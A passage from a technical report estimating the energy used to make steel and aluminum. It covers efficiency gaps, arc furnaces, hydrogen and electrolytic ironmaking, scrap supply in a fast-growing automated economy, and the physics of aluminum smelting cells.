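The gap to best practice is 18% of the total if every plant cold-rolls and finishes its steel. If they all stopped at hot rolling, best practice would be about 2.2 GJ per tonne lower and the gap would be 27%. In the 2010 data, without rolling and with electricity counted as delivered, the route averaged 26.3 GJ per tonne and the best site used 20.5, or 22% less. These comparisons suggest that today's technology could save about a fifth of the energy. Plants would still use more than twice the thermodynamic minimum.

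Gonzalez Hernandez and colleagues estimate that matching the best plants everywhere would save 6.4 billion GJ a year across all routes, which they put at about 25% of the industry's input. But their own average of 24.7 GJ per tonne, multiplied by the 1,435 million tonnes made in 2010, gives an input of 35 billion GJ, so the saving is nearer 18%, again about a fifth. They measure exergy, the part of energy that can do work, and include savings of material as well as fuel.

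Much of the saving would come from recovering heat and gas that steelworks now waste. Chinese steelworks recovered about 25% of their waste heat in 2023, while two of the best recovered 48% and 50%, according to Liu and colleagues. Cooling coke with circulating gas instead of water saves about 1.4 GJ per tonne of coke. At the Xiangtan steelworks in central China, a second cooling stage for hot sinter raised steam output from 34 to 40 tonnes an hour. The works expects such equipment to pay for itself in about three years.

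Scheduling also saves energy. At Shougang Jingtang, a large coastal works, engineers coordinated the furnaces, ladles, casters and rolling mills so that metal spent less time cooling between steps. This reportedly saves 200,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, or about 0.6 GJ per tonne of iron if the works makes 10 million tonnes a year.

### The trend since the 1960s

In the 1960s, steelmaking took about 50 GJ per tonne, according to worldsteel, so the average has fallen by 58%. Oxygen converters replaced open-hearth furnaces, which burned fuel for hours to refine each batch. Continuous casting replaced ingots, which mills had to reheat and roll into slabs, losing more metal as scrap. Furnaces became larger, steelworks captured more of their gas, and arc furnaces melted more scrap. Most of these changes can't be repeated, since continuous casting, for example, already handles 97.4% of the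 world's steel.

The improvement had stopped by 2007, when the average was 20.10 GJ. The average reached its lowest value, 19.53 GJ, in 2018, then rose to 21.03 GJ in 2021 and 21.30 GJ in 2023. In 2024 it fell to 20.95 GJ, which was still 1.42 GJ, or 7%, above the 2018 value.

A shift from scrap to ore can't explain much of the increase in average energy use per tonne. The blast furnace route uses about 14 GJ more per tonne than scrap-based steelmaking, so its share of world output would have had to rise by ten percentage points to account for the whole increase. Converters on that route already made about 70% of the world's steel in 2018.

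Another possible cause is that converters used less scrap and more molten iron. RITE, a Japanese research institute, calculated that an extra 100 kg of iron per tonne of converter steel adds 2.06 GJ. For this to account for the whole rise, converters would have had to halve their scrap use between 2018 and 2024, a cut of about 100 kg per tonne. A smaller cut may have contributed.

Steelworks also use more energy per tonne when they run below capacity, because furnaces and buildings lose heat at any output. Chinese data may show this effect. In May 2025, large Chinese steelmakers used 2.11% less energy in total than a year earlier but 2.14% more per tonne, according to SMM's *CISA* (2025). These figures imply that output fell by about 4%. A narrower measure that counts only the main production steps rose by just 0.06%, so the increase came almost entirely from outside those steps. SteelOrbis'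 *China’s energy consumption per metric ton of steel up 1.66 percent* (2026) reports the same pattern for February 2026. But low output can't explain the nearly 8% rise in energy intensity between 2018 and 2021, because world production grew from 1,831 to 1,963 million tonnes over that period.

Changes in the sample are the most likely main cause. The 7% rise is within the variation between sites that comes from differences in their rolling and coating lines, and a few large works joining or leaving the sample could shift the average. There is little sign that furnaces have become less efficient. At 143 Chinese companies in an efficiency program, energy use fell by 2.5% in blast furnaces and 12.2% in converters from 2023 to 2025, according to SunSirs' *Over 80% of China's Crude Steel Capacity Achieved Ultra-Low Emissions* (2026). These companies were trying to save energy, so the rest of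 the industry probably improved less. worldsteel's separate figures for the blast furnace route start in 2022 and stayed between 23.88 and 24.24 GJ, a series too short and flat to establish what happened before then.

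## Steel from scrap, natural gas, hydrogen and electrolysis

Electric arc furnaces made 30.3% of the world's steel in 2025, according to EUWID's *Scrap use in global steel production rises in 2025* (2026). They melt mainly scrap, but many also use new iron, so steel made from scrap has a smaller share of world output, about 21% according to IRENA's *Iron and steel*. The new iron can come from a blast furnace or from a shaft furnace that runs on natural gas or, in newer designs, hydrogen. Some companies are also trying to make iron by electrolysis, the way smelters make aluminum.

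### Melting scrap with an arc

An arc furnace is a steel vessel lined with heat-resistant brick, usually with three graphite electrodes that reach through the roof. A crane drops in the scrap, and arcs between the electrodes and the metal melt it, often in less than an hour. Operators also blow in oxygen and carbon, which form bubbles of carbon monoxide that make the slag foam. The foam covers the arcs, so more of their heat reaches the steel and less reaches the walls.

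Electric arc furnaces in the United States use about 440 kWh of electricity per tonne of steel, according to Zhuo, Al-Harbi and Pistorius (2024) in *Feature Engineering to Embed Process Knowledge*. *Analysis of EAF Energy Efficiency Characteristics Based on Industrial Data* (2026), a survey of 56 Chinese furnaces, gives almost the same average for conventional furnaces that melt only scrap. Furnaces that preheat the scrap with their own exhaust gas use less electricity.

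| Furnace type | Electricity (kWh per tonne) | All energy put in (kWh per tonne) | Share that ends up as heat in the steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, all scrap | 441 | 709 | 57% |
| Scrap enters on a conveyor through the exhaust duct | 369 | 570 | 68% |
| Scrap waits in a shaft above the furnace | 308 | 484 | 81% |

The second column includes energy from natural gas and coal, and the heat released when carbon, silicon and some of the iron burn. In each case the steel leaves the furnace with about 400 kWh (1.4 GJ) of heat per tonne, slightly more than the 1.27 GJ minimum for melting scrap, because operators heat the steel past its melting point. Slag, exhaust gas and cooling water carry off the rest of the energy.

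The figures for shaft preheating are the least certain. They come from five furnaces, and the researchers assumed that exhaust gas supplied all the preheating. If some plants also burned fuel for it, the real saving is smaller.

Scrap is scarce in China, so about two thirds of the conventional furnaces in the survey also used molten iron from blast furnaces. Every 10% of molten iron in the charge cut electricity use by about 50 kWh per tonne, and a few furnaces with more than 70% molten iron used almost no electricity. Coke had already supplied that energy in the blast furnace. An arc furnace's electricity use is therefore hard to interpret unless the source also reports what the charge contained.

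### From 440 kWh to 9.84 GJ

worldsteel puts the energy intensity of the scrap route at 9.84 GJ per tonne of crude steel in 2024. The furnace's 440 kWh is only 1.6 GJ, a sixth of that.

Much of the gap comes from the factor used to convert electricity to GJ. CTCN's *Energy Reporting Guideline for Thailand Iron & Steel Industries* reproduces the energy factors in ISO's standard for steelworks emissions, which is based on worldsteel's data guide. The factor for electricity is 9.8 GJ per MWh, the fuel a 37% efficient power station would burn to generate it, so the 440 kWh becomes 4.3 GJ. ISO revised its default emission factors in 2024, so worldsteel's current energy factor may differ slightly.

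The rest comes from fuel and from steps outside the furnace. The standard also counts the energy for making oxygen (6.9 GJ per 1,000 cubic meters) and burnt lime (4.5 GJ per tonne), even if another company makes them. Oda (2022), in *Estimated energy intensity in 2019*, adds 2.96 GJ for refining, casting, reheating and hot rolling. A rough breakdown, assuming 35 cubic meters of oxygen and 40 kg of lime per tonne of steel, looks like this:

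| Part of the scrap route | GJ per tonne of crude steel |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the arc furnace | 4.3 |
| Fuel and other chemical heat in the furnace | 1.0 |
| Making oxygen and lime | 0.4 |
| Refining, casting, reheating and hot rolling | 3.0 |
| Remainder | 1.1 |
| Total | 9.8 |

The remainder probably includes energy for exhaust fans, cold rolling and coating. Some of it also goes into making new iron, because worldsteel's scrap category covers any arc furnace route with more than 70% scrap.

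Figures for whole steelworks support this breakdown. In worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, electricity accounts for 50 to 70% of the scrap route's energy, or 500 to 700 kWh per tonne at 9.8 GJ per MWh. worldsteel's *#steelFacts* (2026) gives an average of 2.3 GJ (640 kWh) per tonne for arc furnace steel. Argus Media, a price-reporting agency, assumes about 670 kWh for new Italian furnaces, based on steel output and power demand in 2025. A steelworks thus uses roughly one and a half times as much electricity as its furnace alone.

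### Natural gas and the shaft furnace

A direct reduction plant removes the oxygen from iron ore without melting it. Pellets of ore sink slowly through a tall shaft while gas at 800 to 1,000 °C rises between them. The gas is mostly hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which the plant makes from natural gas, for example by reacting it with carbon dioxide from the shaft's own exhaust:

CH₄ + CO₂ → 2 CO + 2 H₂

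Both gases remove oxygen from the ore, and solid, porous iron comes out at the bottom. The charge never melts, so it doesn't need coke to support it.

The drawback of direct reduction is that the rock in the ore stays in the iron. The arc furnace must melt it into slag, which takes about 0.5 kWh per kilogram, so these plants need rich ore. Zhuo and colleagues analyzed a furnace that runs on about 80% direct reduced iron, which contained 5.3% rock and had 8% of its iron atoms still bound to oxygen. An older formula for European furnaces adds 80 kWh for each tonne of direct reduced iron, but the increase in this plant's data was much larger.

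worldsteel gives 23.30 GJ per tonne for steel made this way in 2024, close to the 23.88 GJ of the blast furnace route. It doesn't collect data on how much steel the world makes from direct reduced iron, so its staff estimate the tonnage by which they divide the energy. The rise from 22.25 GJ in 2022 may therefore say more about the estimate than about the plants.

The similarity to the blast furnace's energy use also depends on counting electricity as the fuel needed to generate it. The next table converts worldsteel's totals to final energy, using its ranges for the share of electricity in each route. The conversion assumes that the shares count electricity at 9.8 GJ per MWh, as the totals appear to.

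| Route | Electricity as fuel (GJ per tonne) | Share of electricity | Electricity as delivered (GJ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 23.88 | 10–15% | 21.6–22.4 |
| Direct reduced iron, natural gas | 23.30 | 25–40% | 17.4–19.6 |
| Scrap | 9.84 | 50–70% | 5.5–6.7 |

The natural gas route uses roughly 10 to 20% less final energy than the blast furnace route. It has no coke ovens, and the plant sends most of the unused gas back through the shaft or burns it to heat the process.

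### Hydrogen

The same kind of shaft can run on hydrogen alone:

Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

Three moles of hydrogen weigh 6.05 grams and yield 111.7 grams of iron, so a tonne of iron takes 54 kg of hydrogen. If the hydrogen comes from splitting water with electricity, the energy per tonne of steel is approximately:

| Step | MWh per tonne |
|---|---|
| Making 54 kg of hydrogen at 50 kWh per kg | 2.7 |
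| Heat for the shaft | 0.4 |
| Melting the hot iron in an arc furnace | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.5 |

Making the hydrogen takes more than three quarters of the electricity. Burning a kilogram of hydrogen releases at most 39.4 kWh, so an electrolyzer that uses 50 kWh per kilogram is 79% efficient.

The shaft needs heat because hydrogen's reaction with ore, unlike carbon monoxide's, absorbs heat, about 99 kilojoules per mole of Fe₂O₃, or 0.25 MWh per tonne of iron. Heating the iron to 800 °C takes another 0.15 MWh. Only part of the hydrogen reacts on each pass, so the plant cools the exhaust, condenses the water and recycles the remaining hydrogen. With good heat exchangers, this loop adds little to the total energy use.

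Melting cold direct reduced iron would take about 0.53 MWh by the older formula. Charging the iron into the arc furnace at about 600 °C saves roughly 0.14 MWh, if each 100 °C saves 25 kWh as it did for preheated scrap in the Chinese survey. Two smaller effects on hydrogen demand roughly cancel. The shaft leaves some ore unreduced, which lowers demand, while the arc furnace loses some iron to slag, which raises it.

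Zhuo and colleagues also quote about 3.5 MWh per tonne for this route, and planners at Sweden's HYBRIT project reached a similar figure in 2018. According to GMK Center's *Electricity price determines competitiveness of green steelmaking*, the scrap route uses 5 times as much electricity as the blast furnace route, the natural gas route 8 times and the hydrogen route 37 to 40 times. If the scrap route uses 440 kWh per tonne, the hydrogen route uses 3.3 to 3.5 MWh. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all come from the same kind of calculation. Pilot plants can't confirm them, since a small shaft loses far more heat per tonne than a large one.

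Making a tonne of liquid steel with hydrogen takes 3.5 MWh of electricity, or 12.6 GJ of final energy, which is less than the 14.6 GJ that the best blast furnace plants use up to casting. If the electricity came from burning fuel, the same steel would take 34 GJ of primary energy, so hydrogen saves energy only when the electricity comes from a source such as solar, wind or hydropower.

The total electricity needed is the larger obstacle. Using hydrogen to make the 1,280 million tonnes of steel that oxygen converters produced in 2025 would take about 4,500 TWh a year, or about 14% of the world's electricity. An automated economy that chose hydrogen over coal would have to build the generators to supply that electricity before it could make the steel.

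### Hydrogen plants in late 2026

HYBRIT is a joint project of the steelmaker SSAB, the iron ore miner LKAB and the power company Vattenfall. Its pilot plant in Luleå, in northern Sweden, first made iron with hydrogen in 2021, at about one tonne an hour. The partners planned to have a much larger plant running by 2026 but have postponed it.

Stegra, a Swedish company building a steelworks in nearby Boden, went straight to full scale. It plans to install about 740 MW of electrolyzers to supply a shaft furnace making 2.1 million tonnes of iron a year. Running at full power all year, the electrolyzers would use 3.1 MWh per tonne of iron. At 2.7 MWh per tonne, they would need to run for only about seven-eighths of the year, so the design is consistent with the energy calculation above.

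Funding problems have delayed the plant. Stegra closed a financing round in June (Argus Media, *Stegra closes €1.4bn funding for low-carbon steel plant*, 2026) and was reviewing its timetable (Dagens PS, *Stegras räddningspaket i hamn*, 2026). By September, it needed at least 10 billion kronor more, according to Realtid's *Tidningskällor* (2026). In late November, sources put the gap at 20 billion kronor, more than the June round had raised (Dagens PS, *Källor*, 2026). On November 27, the advisory firm Greenhill began reviewing Stegra's finances for the Swedish government (Silva, *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra*, 2026).

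Chinese steelmakers started larger plants sooner by using gas that was already available. In 2023 HBIS opened a shaft furnace in Hebei province with a capacity of 600,000 tonnes a year. It runs on coke oven gas, which is more than half hydrogen. At the end of that year Baosteel started a shaft furnace at Zhanjiang with a capacity of about a million tonnes a year, designed for a mixture of natural gas, coke oven gas and hydrogen. These plants show that large shaft furnaces can run on hydrogen-rich gas, but not what it would cost to make all the hydrogen with electricity.

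### Electrolysis of iron ore

Electrolysis uses electric current instead of hydrogen to separate iron from oxygen. Each iron atom in Fe₂O₃ needs three electrons, so a tonne of iron takes 1.44 million ampere-hours of charge, and every volt across the cell adds 1.44 MWh per tonne. The Gibbs energy of the reaction corresponds to 1.28 volts, or 1.85 MWh per tonne, which is the 6.6 GJ minimum for an ideal electrical process. Real cells run at higher voltages and therefore use more energy.

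In molten oxide electrolysis, the ore dissolves in a bath of other oxides at about 1,600 °C. Oxygen bubbles off at the upper electrode, the anode, and iron collects at the bottom as a liquid, so the process needs no arc furnace. A carbon anode would burn in the oxygen, so developers had to find a metal alloy that survives it. Boston Metal, the US company that has taken the process furthest, has put the energy use at about 4 MWh per tonne. GMK Center's multiple of 41 works out at 3.6 MWh. In 2025 Boston Metal made about a tonne of metal in a cell with several anodes.

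The other method uses a water-based solution at around 100 °C or less. In one version, iron from fine ore suspended in hot caustic soda builds up as a solid plate on the negative electrode. Laboratory cells have run at about 1.7 volts. If 95% of the current makes iron, a cell at that voltage uses 2.6 MWh per tonne, and melting the plates adds about 0.5 MWh. The total of 3.1 MWh is about a tenth below the hydrogen route, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. ArcelorMittal has built a pilot in France, and the US company Electra has a pilot that dissolves the ore in acid first.

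Neither form of electrolysis yet clearly uses less energy than the hydrogen route, and cells in water also need a lot of space. At a typical 1,000 amperes per square meter, each square meter of cathode makes about 6 tonnes of iron a year, so a plant making a million tonnes a year would need about 170,000 square meters. Molten oxide cells can carry roughly ten times the current per square meter.

### How far scrap can replace ore

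Melting scrap uses about an eighth as much electricity as making steel from ore with hydrogen. The share of this saving that a growing economy can get depends on its growth rate and how long its machines last.

Suppose that steel use grows at a rate λ and that every machine lasts L years. The machines wearing out today date from L years ago, when steel use was smaller by a factor of e^(−λL). Even if recyclers recover every tonne, then:

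scrap from worn-out machines / steel demand = e^(−λL)

If the economy doubles every T years, this equals 2^(−L/T).

| Doubling time | Machines last 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years (growth of 1% a year) | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| 10 years | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 years | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 years | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The formula roughly matches today's scrap use if steel products last about 40 years and some of the metal is lost. The Bureau of International Recycling, quoted by EUWID, estimates that the world uses about 630 million tonnes of steel scrap a year, equal to 34% of steel output. Output 40 years ago was about 720 million tonnes, 39% of today's. The match is partly luck, because the 630 million tonnes include factory offcuts, which return within months and don't add to the metal in finished goods. Old scrap therefore supplies less than 34%.

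OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* projects output growth of only 1.0% a year to 2030. If growth stayed that slow for decades, scrap could eventually supply about two thirds of demand. Steelmakers would still need some new iron, partly to dilute copper from motors and wiring, which is hard to remove from scrap and makes steel crack during hot rolling.

If an economy doubles every two years and its machines last 20 years, its own scrap supplies only 0.1% of its steel. Variation in lifetimes raises this share, even if the average stays the same. If half the steel went into machines that last 5 years and half into ones that last 35, the average would still be 20 years, but scrap would supply about 9%.

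Recycling existing steel could supply a fast-growing economy only temporarily. If that economy started at today's level of output, the present flow of scrap would cover 34% of its steel demand at first, 17% after two years and about 4% after six. Buildings, vehicles and machines also hold very roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel, which would last about five and a half years at that rate of growth if people were willing to give up all of it.

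Scrap could supply the automated sector for longer if the sector started small. If it used 10 million tonnes of steel a year and doubled every two years, the world's present scrap supply could meet its needs for about 12 years. But existing steelworks already melt that scrap and would have to replace it with iron from ore, so the automated sector's lower energy use per tonne would not reduce the world's total energy use.

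## Aluminum from bauxite to metal

Aluminum bonds to oxygen so strongly that carbon can remove the oxygen only at around 2,000 °C, so nothing like a blast furnace can make the metal cheaply. Smelters use electricity instead, nearly 1,000 TWh a year according to *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells* (Wong, Larkin and colleagues, 2025). That is about 3% of the world's electricity. Steelworks on the blast furnace route make 17 times the tonnage with about a third as much electricity.

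The table gives typical, rounded values per tonne of new metal for each step that Mission Possible Partnership's *Aluminium Technical Appendix* lists for a mine-to-metal account. The last column assumes that a 40% efficient power station supplies the smelter.

| Step | Final energy (GJ per tonne of aluminum) | Primary energy (GJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining 4.75 tonnes of bauxite | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Refining it into 1.9 tonnes of alumina | 20 | 20 |
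| Making the carbon anodes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Carbon that the anodes lose in the cell | 14 | 14 |
| Smelting, with 14 MWh of electricity | 50 | 125 |
| Casting | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 162 |

The World Economic Forum puts primary aluminum at about 70 GJ per tonne, which matches the energy used by the refinery and the smelter alone. The largest omission is the anode carbon, which smelters buy as a raw material although it supplies energy as a fuel does.

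The primary energy total ranges from about 87 GJ with hydropower, counted by its physical energy content, to about 190 GJ with old coal power stations. Most European smelting now runs on low-carbon electricity, according to European Aluminium's *Environmental Profile Report 2024* (2025).

### The Bayer process

Bauxite contains 30 to 60% alumina, mixed with iron oxides, silica and clay. Nearly all refineries extract it by the Bayer process, which works because alumina dissolves in hot caustic soda and iron oxide does not. First, in digestion, the refinery heats ground bauxite with caustic soda under pressure. For bauxite in which the aluminum is present as a hydroxide, the reaction is:

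Al(OH)₃ + NaOH → NaAl(OH)₄

The undissolved residue, known as red mud, settles out. The clear liquid then cools in tall tanks for a day or more, and added seed crystals make the hydroxide come back out of solution. This step is precipitation, and it frees the caustic soda for another round. Finally, calcination roasts the crystals at about 1,000 °C to drive off water and leave a white powder:

2 Al(OH)₃ → Al₂O₃ + 3 H₂O

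Refineries use roughly 10.5 GJ per tonne of alumina on average. The International Aluminium Institute's average includes all energy used at the refinery and excludes plants that start from ores other than bauxite, which make less than 1% of the world's alumina. Calcination uses about 3 GJ of this. The reaction alone absorbs 1.8 GJ if the water leaves as steam, so good calciners are already fairly close to the theoretical minimum.

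Most of the other 7 or 8 GJ goes into steam. Each pass precipitates only part of the dissolved alumina, so the plant must circulate more than ten cubic meters of liquid per tonne of alumina, heating and cooling it each time. Heat exchangers recover much but not all of this heat. The plant must also boil off the water it uses to wash caustic soda out of the mud.

Energy use also depends on the type of ore. According to CRU's *Industry Report for Project 618* (2025), tropical bauxites, in which each alumina unit carries three water molecules, dissolve at 140 °C, while bauxites with only one, which include all of China's, need 230 to 270 °C. Tropical bauxites made up 57% of world supply in 2023.

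### The Hall–Héroult cell

Alumina melts above 2,000 °C, too hot for any practical cell. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently solved this problem by dissolving alumina in molten cryolite, a fluoride of sodium and aluminum. Modern cells run at 955 to 970 °C.

A cell is a shallow steel box with a carbon lining, 9 to 12 m long and 3 to 4 m wide, according to *Commercializing metal production in the modern era* (2014). Between 16 and 56 carbon blocks, the anodes, hang in the molten salt. Current flows down from them through a few centimeters of salt into a pool of liquid aluminum, which lies at the bottom because it is denser. Aluminum forms at the surface of the pool. The oxygen goes to the anodes and burns them:

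2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

By this equation, producing a tonne of aluminum consumes 334 kg of carbon. Real cells consume about 420 kg, because air and carbon dioxide also react with the hot anodes. Workers must replace each anode after about four weeks.

The cell's electricity use follows from Faraday's law, which ties the amount of metal to the electric charge. Each aluminum atom needs three electrons. A tonne contains 37,060 moles of aluminum, and a mole of electrons carries 96,485 coulombs, so:

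37,060 × 3 × 96,485 = 1.073 × 10¹⁰ coulombs = 2,980 kAh

Multiplying charge by voltage gives energy. Some of the current is wasted, because a little of the metal dissolves back into the salt and reacts with the carbon dioxide. Dividing by the current efficiency, the share of current that ends up as metal, corrects for this. At 4.2 volts and 94%:

2,980 kAh × 4.2 V / 0.94 = 13,300 kWh = 13.3 MWh per tonne

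The 2014 paper gives ranges of 4.0 to 4.5 volts for cell voltage and 85 to 95% for current efficiency. Electrolysis therefore uses between 12.5 MWh per tonne of aluminum, at the lowest voltage and highest efficiency, and 15.8 MWh, at the highest voltage and lowest efficiency.

Each volt across the cell therefore requires about 3.2 MWh per tonne of aluminum, so the breakdown of cell voltage also shows where the energy goes. The split below is typical of a modern cell.

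| Part of the voltage | Volts | MWh per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the reaction with carbon | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Extra push to run the reactions at a useful speed | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Resistance of the molten salt and gas bubbles | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Resistance of the anodes and the carbon lining | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Conductors between cells | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.2 | 13.3 |

The largest voltage drop is across the salt between the anode and the metal. Narrowing this gap by a centimeter would save roughly 0.4 volts, or 1.3 MWh per tonne of aluminum. However, magnetic forces from the large current make the surface of the molten metal rise and fall, and the cell short-circuits if the metal touches an anode. In the cell that Wong and colleagues modeled, the gap is normally 2.8 cm and must not fall below 2.5 cm.

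### Why a cell has to lose heat

Wong and colleagues put the energy needed for the reaction, dissolving the alumina and heating the raw materials at 6.6 MWh per tonne. Of the 13.3 MWh of electricity used per tonne, another 0.6 MWh is lost in the outside conductors, and the remaining 6.1 MWh, nearly half the total, escapes as heat through the walls, the lining and the crust on top.

The cell's sides must lose heat to stay intact, which limits how much better insulation can help. Molten cryolite corrodes almost any material that could hold it, and the sides survive only because a layer of the salt freezes onto them. The cell in the model needs at least 2 cm of this layer. If the wall kept its heat in, the layer would melt and the salt would start to corrode the side.

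Designers can therefore cut the heat loss only if they also cut the heat produced, by lowering the resistance or the current. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Mass Coupled Modeling and Optimal Scheduling of Aluminum Smelting Loads*, treat cell voltage as a fixed part plus a part proportional to the current. In the table above, these parts are 1.8 and 2.4 volts. Raising the current by 20% then increases the voltage to 4.7 volts and the energy to 14.8 MWh per tonne. The added metal alone takes an average of about 22 MWh per tonne. The cell would also have to shed nearly 50% more heat, so operators who raise the current usually narrow the gap or add cooling.

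Other designs are meant mainly to save power. The Norwegian producer Norsk Hydro designed a pilot line at Karmøy, opened in 2018, to use only 12.3 MWh per tonne.

### What smelters use

The 13.3 MWh is a DC value as the International Aluminium Institute defines it. The institute's AC value also includes rectifier losses and auxiliary equipment, which typically add around half a megawatt-hour, so the same cell would use nearly 14 MWh AC. The DC value is a better measure of a cell's design, and the AC value is closer to what a power supplier has to deliver.

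Smelting a tonne of aluminum now takes a world average of about 14 MWh of AC electricity. Chinese smelters average about 13.5 MWh, and most other regions fall between roughly 14.5 and 15.5 MWh. China's smelters use the least largely because most were built after 2000, while Europe and North America have many older cells that run at lower currents. *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) lists plant age, anode type, salt chemistry and how fully plants run among the causes of differences between countries.

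The International Aluminium Institute counts Russia as part of Europe in its regional averages. The averages leave out Iran and Malaysia, which the institute lists among the countries whose producers do not report.

The world average electricity use for smelting has fallen by nearly a fifth since 1980, when it was about 17 MWh per tonne of aluminum. Smelters replaced old cells, whose anodes baked in place from a soft paste, with cells that use ready-baked blocks. Computers began feeding alumina in small, frequent doses. Engineers also learned to arrange the conductors so that their magnetic fields disturb the metal less, which allowed larger cells and a smaller gap between the anode and the metal. Much of the later improvement came from China's rising share of output, but that effect is running out because the Chinese government caps smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year.

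### Anodes that don't burn

Splitting alumina into aluminum and oxygen takes 8.6 MWh per tonne of metal at room temperature, and heating and melting the metal adds 0.4 MWh, for a minimum of 9.0 MWh (32.5 GJ). A carbon anode lowers the electrical minimum to 6.0 MWh, because burning 334 kg of carbon releases the other 3.0 MWh inside the cell. Today's typical cell uses 2.2 times this electrical minimum.

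Inert anodes, made of metal alloys or ceramics that do not burn, release pure oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. Without burning carbon, the reaction needs at least 2.2 volts instead of 1.2, and electricity has to supply the full 9.0 MWh.

Oxygen forms more easily on a suitable inert anode than carbon dioxide does on carbon, which might win back 0.4 volts. An inert-anode cell that was otherwise the same would then need about 4.8 volts, or 15.2 MWh. That is 14% more electricity, but no anode carbon:

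| DC energy per tonne of aluminum | Carbon anodes | Inert anodes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 13.3 MWh | 15.2 MWh |
| Electricity and anodes, final energy | 63 GJ | 55 GJ |
| Electricity and anodes, primary energy at 40% | 135 GJ | 137 GJ |

The comparison leaves out the energy for making the inert anodes, which should be small if they last for years. Inert anodes use less final energy than carbon anodes and about the same primary energy. In an economy powered by solar panels, they would require more panels but no petroleum coke, the oil-refinery residue that most anodes are made of.

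An inert-anode cell would have to save another 0.6 volts to use no more electricity than today's cells, equal to the saving from narrowing the gap between the electrodes by 1.5 cm. The gap in a flat cell cannot be narrowed that much because the pool of metal rises and falls. Some developers therefore place the electrodes vertically and close together, with the metal running down the cathodes.

The older obstacle is durability, because the salt slowly dissolves most candidate anode materials, which also contaminates the metal. ELYSIS, a joint venture of Alcoa and Rio Tinto, first made aluminum in a 100 kA cell in November 2021, according to CIM Magazine. On November 13, 2025, ELYSIS (2025) announced that a cell designed for 450 kA was running at the end of a potline (a row of cells wired in series) at Rio Tinto's smelter in Alma, Quebec. A cell of that size can make more than 3 tonnes of aluminum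 a day, as much as an ordinary modern cell.

Rio Tinto also plans a demonstration plant in Quebec, as Fastmarkets' *Rio Tinto to install zero-carbon smelting technology ELYSIS at demonstration plant* reports. It would have ten of the 100 kA cells and make about 2,500 tonnes a year. In Russia, Rusal has run inert-anode cells at its Krasnoyarsk smelter that each make about a tonne a day.

Norsk Hydro is trying to avoid the problem with a process called HalZero, which turns alumina into aluminum chloride, splits that by electrolysis and reuses the chlorine. *'Zero-emission' aluminum production switches up the chemical equation* (Uko, 2026) reports that researchers have made aluminum this way. CRU's *Innovation drives progress in low carbon aluminium production* (2026) describes such technologies as nearing demonstration at commercial scale. No smelter relies on them yet, so carbon anodes remain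 the right basis for estimating the energy used to make aluminum in the next few years.

### Remelting scrap

Heating aluminum from room temperature and melting it takes about 1.1 GJ per tonne. The World Economic Forum puts the energy for new metal at 70 GJ per tonne and for recycled metal at 5% of that, which would be 3.5 GJ. CRU gives a saving of 90 to 95%, which would mean up to 7 GJ on the same base. The range is wide partly because scrap varies. Clean factory offcuts need little more than melting, while old cans and car parts must be sorted and stripped of paint, and thin pieces lose metal by burning in the furnace.

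Recycling saves much more energy for aluminum than for steel. New aluminum takes 10 to 20 times as much energy to make as recycled aluminum, while new steel takes two or three times as much as steel from scrap.

Recycled aluminum supplied 30% of the world's consumption in 2024, according to CRU. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Aluminum in December 2025* (2026) reports that the United States recovered 3.64 million tonnes from scrap in 2025 and smelted 0.66 million. But 56% of the recovered metal came from factory offcuts and rejects, and recycling these doesn't add to the amount of aluminum in use.

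Recyclers can't easily remove impurities from molten aluminum. Blowing in oxygen, which removes carbon from steel, would burn the aluminum before the iron, silicon or copper mixed with it. Recyclers usually dilute the impurities with new metal or cast the alloy into parts that tolerate them, such as engine blocks.

Growth limits the share of aluminum that can come from scrap, as it does for steel, so in an economy that doubles every two years nearly every tonne would require the full 87 GJ.

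### Why the power can't stop

Aluminum smelters can't shut down for a day when solar power is scarce, because their cells would freeze. A 425 kA cell loses heat at about 0.8 MW, which the current replaces. If the cell holds 10 tonnes of salt and 20 tonnes of metal at 10 °C above the salt's freezing point, the salt starts to freeze about ten minutes after the current stops. Freezing all the salt releases roughly 5 GJ more, equal to less than two hours of heat loss at the original rate. The thickening crust slows the cooling, so operators have a few hours before the cell freezes solid.

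Smaller changes in power are possible but awkward. Shen and colleagues give a safe margin of only 5 to 15 °C above the freezing point, and say that one frozen cell can shut down a whole potline, with restart costs of tens of millions of dollars. Field tests and operating data suggest that smelters can comfortably vary their power by about 1.5 to 4%. Industrial studies put the physically feasible variation in current at 10 to 30%.

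Wong and colleagues simulated a cell that ran 20% above normal power for half of each day and 20% below it for the other half. The cell stayed within its limits because the controls also moved the anodes, narrowing the gap beneath them at high power and widening it at low power. The wider gap produces heat that protects the cell, so part of the reduced power warms the salt instead of making metal.

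During the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, a gas shortage cut aluminum production in Qatar. Argus Media's *Norway's Hydro announces Qatalum shutdown* (2026) reports that Qatar stopped producing liquefied natural gas at Ras Laffan on March 2 after a drone attack. The next day Qatalum, a smelter that depends on Qatari gas and has a capacity of 648,000 tonnes a year, began a shutdown planned to take most of a month. A full restart could take six to twelve months, according to Norsk Hydro's *Qatalum initiates controlled shutdown of aluminium production* (2026). On March 12, with some gas still arriving, the smelter halted the shutdown and kept running at about 60% of capacity. Norsk Hydro (2026) said that keeping the remaining cells running would make a later restart easier.

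The U.S. Geological Survey reports that Bahrain's smelter, Alba, also cut its output in March, but to save raw materials while ships could not pass through the Strait of Hormuz. It closed three potlines, 19% of its capacity. Smelters need a steady supply of alumina as well as power, though alumina is much easier to store than electricity.

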